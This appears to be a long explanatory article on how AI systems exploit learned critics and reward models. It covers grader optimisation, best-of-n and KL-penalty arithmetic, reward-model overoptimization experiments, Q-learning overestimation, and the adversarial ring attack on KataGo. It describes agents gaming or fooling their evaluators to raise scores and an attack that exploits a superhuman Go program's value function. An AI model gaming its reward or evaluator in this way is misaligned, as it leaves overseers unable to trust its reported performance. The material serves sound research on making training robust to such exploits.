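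Many systems combine the two. AlphaZero, for example, uses a network to guess promising moves and a search to check them. The commenter who identified the planning module as the adversary thought language models were different because they had no such module and needed robustness only against hostile users. This was a fair description of a model that just continues text. It is less convincing for a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, because such a model can compare several approaches in its written reasoning even though an amortised network produces each word.

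Training is also a search over the network's weights. If training on a critic's scores worked perfectly, ActorCriticBot would always choose the highest-scoring action, as a direct optimiser would. Real training falls well short of this, so a learned policy will miss many exploits. But it should miss fewer as training improves, so amortisation is a weaker protection for more capable systems.

### Turner's two children

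Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that the trouble comes from one way of designing agents, which he calls grader optimisation. In this design, an actor proposes plans, a grader scores them, and the actor's main or only goal is a high score. Turner objects to finished systems that have this goal, but not to using scores in training.

He imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. She can make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. At first, the two boys act alike. Then the boy who cares about ratings notices that his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and that in his mental model of her, she rates plans slightly higher if they keep him near the teacher. He starts spending less time on his work and more time near the gym. If he becomes vastly more intelligent, he may find that scribbling certain symbols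 on a blackboard and tilting his head by 63 degrees raises the predicted rating from 8 or 9 to 10,000,000. The boy who cares about working hard has no interest in doing this, because it involves no hard work.

Turner doubts that a better grader would solve the problem. It would arise even for goals as simple as petting dogs or planting flowers, if a superintelligent actor searched a wide range of plans for the highest score. He personally estimated a chance of about 95% that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% even if the grader is somewhat smarter. He allows for trivial exceptions, such as a grader that gives 1 to a single plan written out in advance and 0 to everything else, which can't be fooled but is no help in finding new plans.

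Turner also appeals to the non-adversarial principle, which holds that designers shouldn't build a computation that tries to harm them, even if they expect to contain it. At best, such a design wastes computing power, because one part works against another. He thinks grader optimisation has this flaw, since the actor tries to fool the grader and the grader tries to avoid being fooled.

His alternative is an agent with values of its own. Suppose it values making diamonds. It might consider imagining, in detail, a superintelligence designed to trick it into overrating a plan. But it can predict that this would not lead to more diamonds, so it looks for better ways to make them. It will still misjudge some plans, as a person in a bad mood might reject the best of three projects, but it doesn't look for plans that it will misjudge.

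Such values wouldn't have to be exact. Turner thinks of a value as a large collection of learned influences on decisions, so someone who stops salivating at the word "candy" may still like candy and go out of their way to get it. He accepts that such an agent is still vulnerable to misleading inputs from someone else.

Human behaviour gives his argument some support. A 30,000-word book that a genie had optimised to convince a particular reader would probably succeed, but people who knew this would be wary of it, and few would go looking for one. One commenter similarly observed that many inputs can push ChatGPT into unintended behaviour, but that it doesn't steer conversations towards them. However, some people take heroin, often knowing what it may do to them. Having values other than pleasure makes people less likely to exploit their own reward systems, but doesn't prevent it.

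### What selects the plans?

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, accepted that an agent might trick its evaluator but thought that Turner had compared the two designs unfairly. He argued that any system that achieves difficult things must select very strongly among possible plans. Plans selected by an evaluator's score may exploit the evaluator, but a system that selects plans by its own values may have values that are slightly wrong, and strong selection will magnify that error. Turner had assumed that the mother succeeded in making her son value hard work. Shah asked why she wouldn't get a boy who valued difficult work for its own sake, enrolled in ever harder courses and got worse and worse grades.

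The same thing could happen when training an agent to value diamonds. A trainer might mistake a picture of a diamond for a real one and reward the agent, teaching it to value pictures. Or the agent might learn to value pretty, transparent rocks, behave perfectly in training, and later fill the universe with clear quartz. Its designers would have failed even though the agent never fooled an internal grader.

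Considering only a few plans wouldn't avoid the problem either. People usually compare two or three options rather than all possible ones, but some non-random process has already selected the options that occur to them. If that process favours plans like those people have tried before, it offers real protection, but a system limited to familiar plans can't do much that is new.

Turner replied that one kind of error is more dangerous than the other. Imperfect values can still lead to good results, but a single badly overrated plan among an enormous number can ruin a system that searches for the highest score. Another participant thought Turner was asking how a finished agent should make decisions, while Shah was asking how anyone would produce such an agent. Shah agreed, but argued that designers have to answer both questions before they can prefer one design to the other.

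If a robot learns to value tidiness from a critic's scores, the critic's errors during training can become errors in what the robot values. Turner's design may remove the need for a critic that stays accurate when the finished system searches for high-scoring plans. But the design still needs a training signal good enough to produce the right values, and that signal may come from the critic.

In a related objection, Byrnes argued that Turner's case applies only to simple, static graders. A grader could consist of a billion patterns, each with its own grade, and compare a plan with all of them. Removing a few patterns would hardly matter, just as losing one habit doesn't stop a person from liking candy. A grader could also keep learning, and it could mark a plan down for seeming shady, regardless of its expected results.

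Byrnes also thought that Turner's alternative only hid the conflict without removing it. If an agent's idea of a diamond differs from its programmer's, the agent will pursue what it calls diamonds, and the programmer will see it exploiting a loophole. The conflict is then between the agent and the programmer rather than within the agent. Turner later reported that he and Byrnes had talked, and he attributed most of their disagreement to his own unclear writing. He clarified that he was objecting to systems in which the actor mainly or only pursues the grader's output, not to every system that contains a grader.

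This makes the claim more plausible but limits it to fewer systems. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun uses a grader but is not a grader optimiser. Whether a trained AI system is a grader optimiser depends on what it has learned to pursue, which its designers may not be able to tell from its design.

### Generated faces and frozen discriminators

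Yudkowsky once argued that human values are fragile, because leaving out just one of them, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that human faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose hardly looks like a face, yet AI systems that generate faces almost never leave out the nose. She had once seen a generated face made of neon green goo, but she thought that such failures were rare and that developers could make them rarer. A model that learns from many examples is less likely to leave something out than a child drawing from memory or a philosopher listing human values. Grace wrote that if AI learned her values as well as it has learned faces, it might plausibly carry them out better than she does.

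Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, objected that asking such a model for the most face-like image possible would not produce anything very human. A commenter with a machine-learning background thought the objection was confused. The usual way to get a face generator's most typical output is to set all its random inputs to zero, and with the generator StyleGAN2-ADA this produces a normal face.

But a typical face differs from the highest-scoring face, and planning requires a high score. As another commenter pointed out, the most probable essay under a language model might be a single word repeated over and over, which is useless to someone who wants an excellent essay. They need a judge of essays that stays reliable even when a writer or a search does everything possible to get a high score.

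Some face generators are trained as part of a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into pictures and a discriminator scores how real each picture looks. The two train together, so when the generator learns a trick that raises its score, the discriminator can learn to detect it. One commenter predicted that if engineers froze the discriminator and kept training the generator, the generator would start to make strange, inhuman pictures. An actor whose critic no longer gets new labels would have the same problem, which is a reason to retrain the critic as the actor changes.

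The commenter was making a prediction and reported no experiment. The prediction is also compatible with Grace's claim that learned models don't omit important features, which face generators support. Face generators are much weaker evidence that a learned judge of faces, or of good outcomes, would stay accurate on inputs found by searching for its highest score. Several people added that a system could understand human values well and still not act on them, in which case learning them accurately wouldn't be enough.

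One could defend the comparison more ambitiously by proposing that AI systems plan the way diffusion models generate images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a realistic picture remains, and a classifier can steer those steps towards a chosen subject. Similarly, a planner could generate realistic futures while a learned critic steered it towards good ones. Requiring the futures to be realistic would keep the planner away from bizarre exploits.

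The critic of this idea agreed that it works for pictures, but said that it sacrifices quality for typicality. Faces are common in ordinary image collections, so a steered model can produce good faces without straying far from its training data. The critic predicted that a model trained on every kind of image except faces would produce nightmarish faces or none at all, however an engineer steered it. A really good future may differ from the present as much as a face differs from the images that model was trained on. If so, a planner that stays close to what it has seen would be fairly safe but couldn't reach that future.

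### Where the two sides predict different results

Both sides expect reinforcement learning to make an actor repeat an exploit that it has tried and that scored well. The robot arm that Luo and colleagues trained sometimes opened the wrong drawer even before training, so the later increase fits either view. A better test would use an exploit that never came up in training. Suppose the tidiness critic overrates white surfaces, and the robot trains only in rooms without dust sheets. Engineers then leave some white sheets in a room. If the robot has learned a general preference for whiteness, as the blue-paint argument suggests, it may cover the mess with them. If it has learned only the habits that earned good scores, it will pick up the clothes as before. A second robot, trained with a critic that doesn't overrate white, would show how often a robot covers things for other reasons.

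Both sides expect samples from a learned prior, a model of what is typical, to be mostly ordinary faces or ordinary plans, as long as nothing selects among them. They disagree about what happens as the critic's influence grows. Engineers could test this by steering a model towards faces when its training images contained none, or by training a generator against a frozen discriminator and asking people to rate the results. Picking the best of 10,000 sampled faces would be a milder test.

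In open-ended planning, Byrnes and Turner both expect a system that searches widely for the highest score to exploit its critic, and to do so more the longer it searches. But Turner expects an agent with its own values to avoid the critic's errors once it knows about them. Engineers could test this by telling a tidying robot that a poster in front of the camera would earn a perfect score. A robot that pursues the score would put up the poster, and one that values tidiness would not. The test would reveal little if the robot expected people to check, because a robot that pursues the score might then leave the poster alone too.

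Addressing Shah's objection requires a further measurement. A robot might ignore the poster and tidy the room by throwing away all of its owner's belongings. It would not have fooled the critic, since the room really would be tidy, but it would have learned the wrong thing from the critic.

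## How much selection turns a rare failure into a common one?

Suppose one in a million of the pictures that a tidying robot's plans would ordinarily lead to is an exploit, and the critic scores it above all the others. A planner that ignores the scores will almost never choose the exploit. If the planner uses the scores, how often it chooses the exploit depends on how strongly it selects for high scores and on the selection method.

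### Picking the best of *n*

Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* candidates from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score. The exploit wins whenever it is among the candidates. If its share of the base distribution is *p*, this happens with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* at one in a million, the probability is 0.0016% for *n* = 16, about 1% for *n* = 10,000 and 63% for *n* = 1,000,000. It is never more than *np*, so best-of-*n* can make a failure at most *n* times as common.

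Researchers usually measure how far selection has moved a distribution by its KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence from the base distribution:

KL = sum over all *x* of *P*(*x*) · log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*))

Here *Q* is the base distribution and *P* is the distribution after selection. The usual formula for best-of-*n* is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*. With natural logarithms, this gives 1.8 nats for *n* = 16, 8.2 for 10,000 and 12.8 for a million.

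*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers treat it as exact. In the paper's simplest example, a model has two equally likely outputs, so the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as *n* increases. The formula is accurate when every output is so unlikely that the *n* samples contain no duplicates. For the tidying robot, the true divergence can't exceed log 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats, which is its value if the exploit wins every time. The formula exceeds that value at about 2.7 million samples.

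### Penalties and quantilizers

Developers who train a model on a critic's scores often subtract a penalty, *b* times the KL divergence, to keep the model close to where it started. As Beirami and colleagues note, the policy that maximises the penalised score has the same form as ThermodynamicBot, with *b* as the temperature:

*P*(*x*) ∝ *Q*(*x*) · exp(score(*x*)/*b*)

If an exploit scores *A* points more than an ordinary picture, training to this optimum multiplies its odds against that picture by exp(*A*/*b*). Suppose the ordinary pictures' scores differ very little compared with *b*. The one-in-a-million exploit then becomes as likely as all of them together when exp(*A*/*b*) is a million, or *A*/*b* = 13.8. The policy produces the exploit 0.015% of the time if *A*/*b* is 5, and 99.8% of the time if it is 20. Most of that rise happens between 11.5 and 16.1, where the exploit's share goes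 from 9% to 91%. A developer who lowers *b* by less than a third could therefore turn an occasional failure into the usual result.

The formula describes the result of perfect training. A real actor must first find the exploit by chance, and 100,000 independent attempts would have only about a 10% chance of including it. Training could reach the exploit sooner if partial versions of it also scored well.

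*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses a way to approximate the penalised optimum without training. The method draws *n* samples and picks one, with odds that grow exponentially with score. The gap between the method's output distribution and the optimum shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. But for an exploit that has even odds under the optimum, the bound on this gap becomes small only when *n* is well above 250,000, because a smaller pool usually doesn't contain the exploit.

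The size of the exploit's advantage matters only under the penalty. Best-of-*n* uses only the order of the scores, so it selects an exploit that outscores the other samples by a hundredth of a point as often as one that outscores them by a million.

A quantilizer also ignores the margin. It finds the best-scored share *q* of the base distribution and samples from it. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces the idea, which comes from the institute's Jessica Taylor, as an alternative to systems that maximise a score. It illustrates the danger of maximising with a system told to make money on the stock market, whose goal takes no account of whether it causes a crash. With a quantilizer, no input can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. At *q* = 1%, everything in the best-scored group becomes 100 times as likely and everything else becomes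 impossible, so the tidying robot chooses the exploit at most 0.01% of the time.

| How the planner uses the score | Exploit's share of choices | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.0001% | 0 |
| Best of 16 | 0.0016% | 1.8 |
| Best of 10,000 | 1% | 8.2 |
| Best of 1,000,000 | 63% | 12.8 |
| Quantilizer with *q* = 1% | 0.01% | 4.6 |
| KL penalty with *A*/*b* = 5 | 0.015% | 0.0006 |
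| KL penalty with *A*/*b* = 13.8 | 50% | 6.2 |
| KL penalty with *A*/*b* = 20 | 99.8% | 13.8 |

The table shows that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the danger of different methods. The penalised policy produces the exploit half the time at 6.2 nats, while picking the best of 10,000 produces it 1% of the time at 8.2 nats. Most of the divergence in best-of-*n* comes from favouring some ordinary pictures over others. The penalised policy hardly distinguishes between ordinary pictures in this example, so almost all of its divergence comes from making the exploit more likely.

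### Would the best five of 10,000 faces still be faces?

In the forum exchange about ActorCriticBot, one participant bet that if someone sampled 10,000 images from a face generator and kept the five that a face classifier scored highest, all five would still be faces. The other participant agreed and said that choosing from 10,000 is not very strong selection.

The bet depends on how often the generator produces an image that isn't a face but outscores the real ones. If the rate is one in a million, the 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of including such an image, so the bet is very safe. At one in 14,000, the chance is about 50%. For most of the five winners to be exploits, the rate would have to be roughly one in several thousand. Katja Grace's neon green face wouldn't count unless the classifier also scored it above nearly all the normal ones.

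The test would be easy to run, since a person only has to look at five pictures. But if all five were faces, this would show only that such exploits are rarer than about one in 3,300, with 95% confidence. It would show little about what a search through a million images would find.

Gradient ascent changes a picture's pixels step by step to raise its score, much like the attack on the panda photograph, rather than selecting among the generator's samples. It can reach a picture that the generator would practically never produce, so the rarity of such pictures among the generator's samples offers no protection. In the flat-boundary example, making an error rarer slowed random sampling far more than it slowed a search along the gradient.

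An engineer could also use the critic's gradient to adjust the generator's random inputs instead of the pixels. This search could find only pictures the generator can make, but it could reach the rarest of them. The bet on the 10,000 faces therefore supports the claim that sampling from a good model is fairly safe, but it is weak evidence about methods that use the gradient.

### The winner's curse

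Selection can mislead even without exploits. Suppose 10 plans are equally good, and the critic scores each one with an independent, normally distributed error that averages zero. The plan with the highest score has the largest error, which is 1.54 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 plans, the average error of the winner rises to 3.24 standard deviations, and with a million to about 4.9. This is the winner's curse, named after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize the most. It also leads some reinforcement-learning algorithms to overestimate the value of their best-looking actions.

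In a comment on the website Arbital, Sören Mind (2017) compared the winner's curse with adversarial examples. Picking the best of *n* points can be seen as an evolutionary search through the inputs, whereas attacks on classifiers usually follow the gradient. Gradient-based attacks need inputs with many adjustable parts, but the winner's curse can occur whenever there are many candidates with noisy scores.

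If this sort of noise is the only problem, though, selection still helps, just by less than the scores indicate. Suppose the plans' true quality and the critic's errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans scores about 4.6 points above the mean. Half of this is real, so the plan is about 2.3 points better than a typical one. A stronger search would find an even better plan, although the gap between its score and its quality would also grow. If real critics failed only in this way, more selection would never make things worse.

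### What happened when researchers measured it

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as a language model is optimised against a reward model. Asking people to judge enough outputs would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) instead. For each pair of answers, the gold model labelled the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model and scored the results with the gold model.

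The small model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

Best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

α sets how quickly the gold score improves at first, and β how strongly further optimisation drags it down. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* curve after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted what happened up to *n* = 60,000, or about 10 nats. They found the reinforcement-learning curve by trial and error, and it probably fails near the start, where its slope is infinite.

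The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If true quality peaked at the best of 100, the curve would predict that a developer would have to choose from about five million samples to lose the whole gain. The reinforcement-learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, but reinforcement learning increases KL divergence much faster, and no fixed number of samples limits how far it goes.

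Larger reward models were harder to exploit. With the language model and the number of comparisons held constant, α and β for best-of-*n* changed smoothly with the reward model's size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, while β fell as the reward model grew. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than guessing. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons instead of once made no difference.

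In these tests, a larger language model did not exploit its reward model more. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started with a higher gold score, but both models' gold scores peaked at nearly the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

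They attribute most of the fall to outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may learn to score longer answers higher, even when the extra words no longer help. This differs from the one-in-a-million exploit because moderately long answers are common and training can lengthen them a little at a time. Since best-of-*n* can raise a failure's frequency at most *n*-fold, the failures that lowered the gold score in those runs can't have been extremely rare either. If a kind of output made up a tenth of the selected outputs at *n* = 60,000, it must have made up at least one in 600,000 of the original outputs.

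The gold model is also only a stand-in. It shares a design with the smaller models, so it may share some of their mistakes. The experiment can't detect any error that all of them make. Gao and colleagues did not expect their language models to be able to deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they caution that the curves may not hold for models that can.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The penalised formula works against rare exploits only if their scores don't grow too fast. An exploit with base probability *p* needs a score advantage of about *b* · log(1/*p*) to reach even odds. Lowering *p* from one in a million to one in a trillion doubles this advantage, from 13.8*b* to 27.6*b*.

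If scores follow a normal distribution, the one-in-a-trillion score is only about 1.5 times as far above average as the one-in-a-million score. The rarer an exploit is, the further it then falls short of the score needed to outweigh the penalty. If instead the chance of a score above *t* is 1/*t*², the one-in-a-million score is 1,000 and the one-in-a-trillion score is 1,000,000. In that case, for any penalty, some exploit is rare enough and overrated enough to outweigh it.

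*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. It treats the proxy score as the sum of true quality and an error, and calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding *t* shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of *t*. When the error makes the proxy score heavy-tailed, some policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the base policy.

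In the 1/*t*² example, suppose a policy behaves normally except that once in 100,000 attempts it produces an output with a score above a million. This raises its average score by at least 10 points, but its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.00015 nats. True quality hardly changes, because the policy behaves almost exactly as before. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same 10-point gain would require a divergence of at least 50 nats.

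If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, the best policy's true quality instead grows without limit as the penalty weakens. Kwa and colleagues found a similar divide when they replaced the KL penalty with a rule that accepts any output above a threshold, so the problem isn't limited to KL divergence.

The theorem shows that bad policies with excellent penalised scores exist, but training might find other policies instead. A reward that is bounded above also rules out this failure. The tidying robot's reward is log *p*, where *p* is now the classifier's estimated probability that the room is tidy, so it can never exceed zero. Ordinary exploits are still possible. If a typical room gets a reward of −3 and a one-in-a-million exploit gets 0, the exploit reaches even odds once *b* falls to about 0.22.

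To find out which kind of tail real reward models have, Kwa and colleagues tested a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter model Starling. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models read) and had Starling score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores for random tokens and Starling's scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

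A sample of 16,000 texts would include a one-in-a-million exploit less than 2% of the time, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences with a gradient-guided method originally developed for attacking chatbots. The best sequence scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, but Llama would produce it with a probability of only about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A policy that used it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and gain only about 0.02 points. Under a KL penalty, the sequence would become as likely as not only if *b* were below about 0.0014. So a KL penalty can be a strong defence against the strange inputs that gradient searches find, unless their scores are enormous.

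These results suggest light tails, but they cover only two fairly small models. The more reassuring theorem also assumes that the critic's errors are independent of true quality, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. For example, a critic that overrates long answers makes larger errors on long answers than on short ones.

### Later measurements and revisions

Gao's reinforcement-learning curve also describes methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's judgements and found that the curve had half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in *d* fit about as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that quality rises and then falls.

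Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much selection a given amount of data can support. If true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, no policy within *K* nats of the base can gain more than σ√(2*K*) on average. At 8.2 nats, the limit is about 4.05σ. A perfect judge choosing the best of 10,000 would gain about 3.85σ, so best-of-*n* comes close to it. The training data impose a second limit, and together they make the achievable gain grow roughly as

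√(min(log *M*, *K*))

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the critic. The gain from more selection therefore runs out unless the data grow too, and the data have to grow exponentially. Each additional nat of useful selection requires about 2.7 times as many comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested how peak quality depends on the amount of training data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and critics of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They selected from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts. For the smallest critic, √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak quality and log *M* explained 99.0%, so the two fit almost equally well. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger critics. The theory assumes that answer qualities are independent and normally distributed, and the researchers chose among existing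 answers without training a new policy.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) considers unlimited selection. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed proxy will do worse than one that acts without any information, unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. For example, an untrained humanoid robot just falls over, while a superintelligent one with the wrong goal could rearrange the world. The paper also proves Goldilocks' Law, which states that with the right limit on optimisation, an agent can beat the uninformed baseline even if its proxy contains little information, but the law doesn't specify that limit. The first theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other, except perhaps those in the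 same cluster. This is a strong assumption, since critics are trained to generalise from outcomes that people have rated to ones they haven't.

The most recent experiments suggest that a more accurate critic is not always a safer one. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to write stories, using other language models as judges. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing the better of two stories, and others gave only an answer. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but in seven of eight matched comparisons, the answer-only judges produced writers with a higher peak rating from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. The average gap was 126 points on the Elo scale used in chess, which corresponds to winning about two comparisons in three. Similarly, a reasoning judge with 79.2%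 accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

Larger judges generally helped, as in Gao's experiments, even when the judge was already larger than the writer. But with a reasoning judge of fixed size, a writer with 8 billion parameters peaked after about 130 training steps, compared with about 320 for one with 4 billion. This might mean that more capable writers find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause. Weakening the penalty that kept the writer near its starting point raised the peak gold rating from 357 at the strongest setting to 1,122 at the weakest. In that range, further optimisation apparently still did more good than harm.

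The gold ratings may be unreliable. The gold judge was trained on Reddit votes on human-written stories and agreed with those votes 79% of the time. It also gave only answers, as did the judges that came out ahead. A different language model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of writer and chose the answer-only side 42 times, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories by the writer with the higher gold rating began with the same line.

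## What happened to learned critics in control tasks and in Go?

A simulator records how far a robot travelled, and the rules of a board game determine who won, so neither needs a gold model to stand in for true quality. The critics in these fields are also value functions in the strict sense, trained to predict reward or victory. These fields therefore provide the most direct test of whether a learned critic stays accurate when something selects for high scores from it.

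### Why taking a maximum inflates a critic

Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, learns an action value *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total discounted reward a program can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. After each step, it moves this estimate towards

*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

where *s′* is the new situation and the maximum is over the actions *a′* available there. The estimates contain errors, and the maximum favours the ones that are too high.

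This is the winner's curse again, except that the inflated estimate now becomes training data. Most of the error carries over into the estimate for *s*, and then into the estimates for situations that lead to *s*. If every maximum adds an error of *b*, the total overestimate settles at *b*γ/(1 − γ), which is 19*b* when γ is 0.95.

*Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) demonstrated the effect with roulette. A program could place any of 170 one-dollar bets or walk away without betting. Almost every bet loses about 5 cents on average, so the best choice is to walk away. After 100,000 rounds of updates, Q-learning estimated the value of every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. Even with a better schedule of step sizes, its estimates were all more than $9.50.

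The inflation probably starts with early luck, without any attack on the critic or change in the odds. A winning bet on a single number earns $35, and the maximum selects that bet. Since every bet leads back to the same table, 95% of that bet's inflated value then counts toward the estimate for every other bet. Later losses correct the estimates only slowly, because each new result has less weight than the one before.

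Van Hasselt's remedy was to keep two sets of estimates, learned from separate experience. One set picks the best-looking action and the other supplies its value. A bet overvalued by luck in the first set is no more likely than any other to be overvalued in the second. In the roulette test, this method approached the true values much faster, although in general it can underestimate. *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) still describes overestimation as pervasive in many control algorithms.

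### When the agent can't test its critic

When an agent can act, it can try an action the critic overrates. The action then earns less reward than the critic predicted, and the estimate falls. Overestimation can even be useful here, because it leads the agent to explore.

*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) studied what happens without this check by training agents entirely on stored records of another agent's behaviour. Engineers might want to do this where trial and error is expensive or dangerous.

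One of their toy examples is like a machine with a button and two states, A and B. Pressing the button in A earns 1 point and leads to B. Waiting in B earns nothing and leads back to A. The dataset contains only these two steps, which are perfect play. A simple critic values each action by looking up recorded examples of it, and here it has one example of each. With γ = 0.9, it values pressing at 5.26 and waiting at 4.74 in both states. The agent therefore presses the button in B as well, although the dataset has no example of that, with no new records to correct the error.

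The main experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and an algorithm called DDPG, in which the actor follows the critic's gradient. Fujimoto and colleagues gave a new agent three kinds of data:

- everything that another agent had experienced in a million steps of training, with a lot of random variation in its movements
- the experience of another agent that was training at the same time, so that both learned from the same records
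- a million steps by an expert agent that had finished training

In all three cases, the new agent performed significantly worse than the agent that had collected the data, and its critic's estimates were unstable or grew without limit.

The second case is the most informative. Both agents used the same algorithm and data, yet their performance differed greatly in every run. Bad data can't explain this, because the first agent learned well from it. The difference was that the first agent's own actions produced the data, so its critic kept receiving results for the movements it was overrating.

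In the third case, the data contained only expert behaviour. The new Hopper agent soon drifted towards movements the expert had never made, because the critic overrated them, and it failed to learn the task. An error in the critic can therefore harm an actor that follows the critic's gradient, even if the actor never encountered that error in training. ActorCriticBot's defender argued that such errors are harmless, which may still be true for an actor that learns only from the scores of actions it has taken.

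Fujimoto and colleagues then restricted what the actor could choose. In their method, BCQ, one network proposes movements similar to those in the data, another may adjust them slightly, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated value. BCQ matched or beat the agent that had collected the data in every task. When the researchers allowed larger adjustments on the expert data, giving the agent more freedom to pursue a high score from the critic, performance fell and the critic became less stable.

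The failure depends on how much of the task the data covers. DDPG learned two very simple tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from only 5,000 steps of random movement. Random movement covers most of what a pendulum can do but very little of what a hopping robot can.

The problem also occurs in Atari video games. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested several methods on fixed datasets from these games. Most did worse than the program that had generated the data, and the methods with stable value estimates performed best. Later methods deliberately lower the critic's value estimates for unfamiliar actions.

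### An attack on a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. A player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, released in 2019, was the strongest publicly available Go program when researchers attacked it. Its neural network suggests moves and has a value function, which estimates the probability of winning from a given position. Before each move, KataGo looks ahead, using both outputs to decide which continuations to examine.

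Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker program to beat the Go program KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but they didn't use its weights or gradients. The attacker learned by playing against a fixed version of KataGo. During play, it looked ahead by using KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first attacker used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

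They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and this attacker won by a different method. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's, then surrounds the ring and captures it. Training the attacker took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, or 10% according to a later estimate of KataGo's training computation. The table shows the new attacker's results against KataGo without the extra rule.

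| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. More search helped, but KataGo still lost most games even at 10 million positions. The last two rates come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be chance.

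The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo's critic misjudges the ring. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the stones. A person could avoid the loss by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

A Go expert on the research team studied the attacker's games and learned to use the trick without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each examined 100,000 positions per move. Other people have since used the trick against several more Go programs.

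The human wins show that the weakness is a broad misjudgment of one kind of shape, rather than a precise sequence of moves that only a computer could find. They also show that using an exploit may require much less access than finding it.

### Why self-play had not removed the weakness

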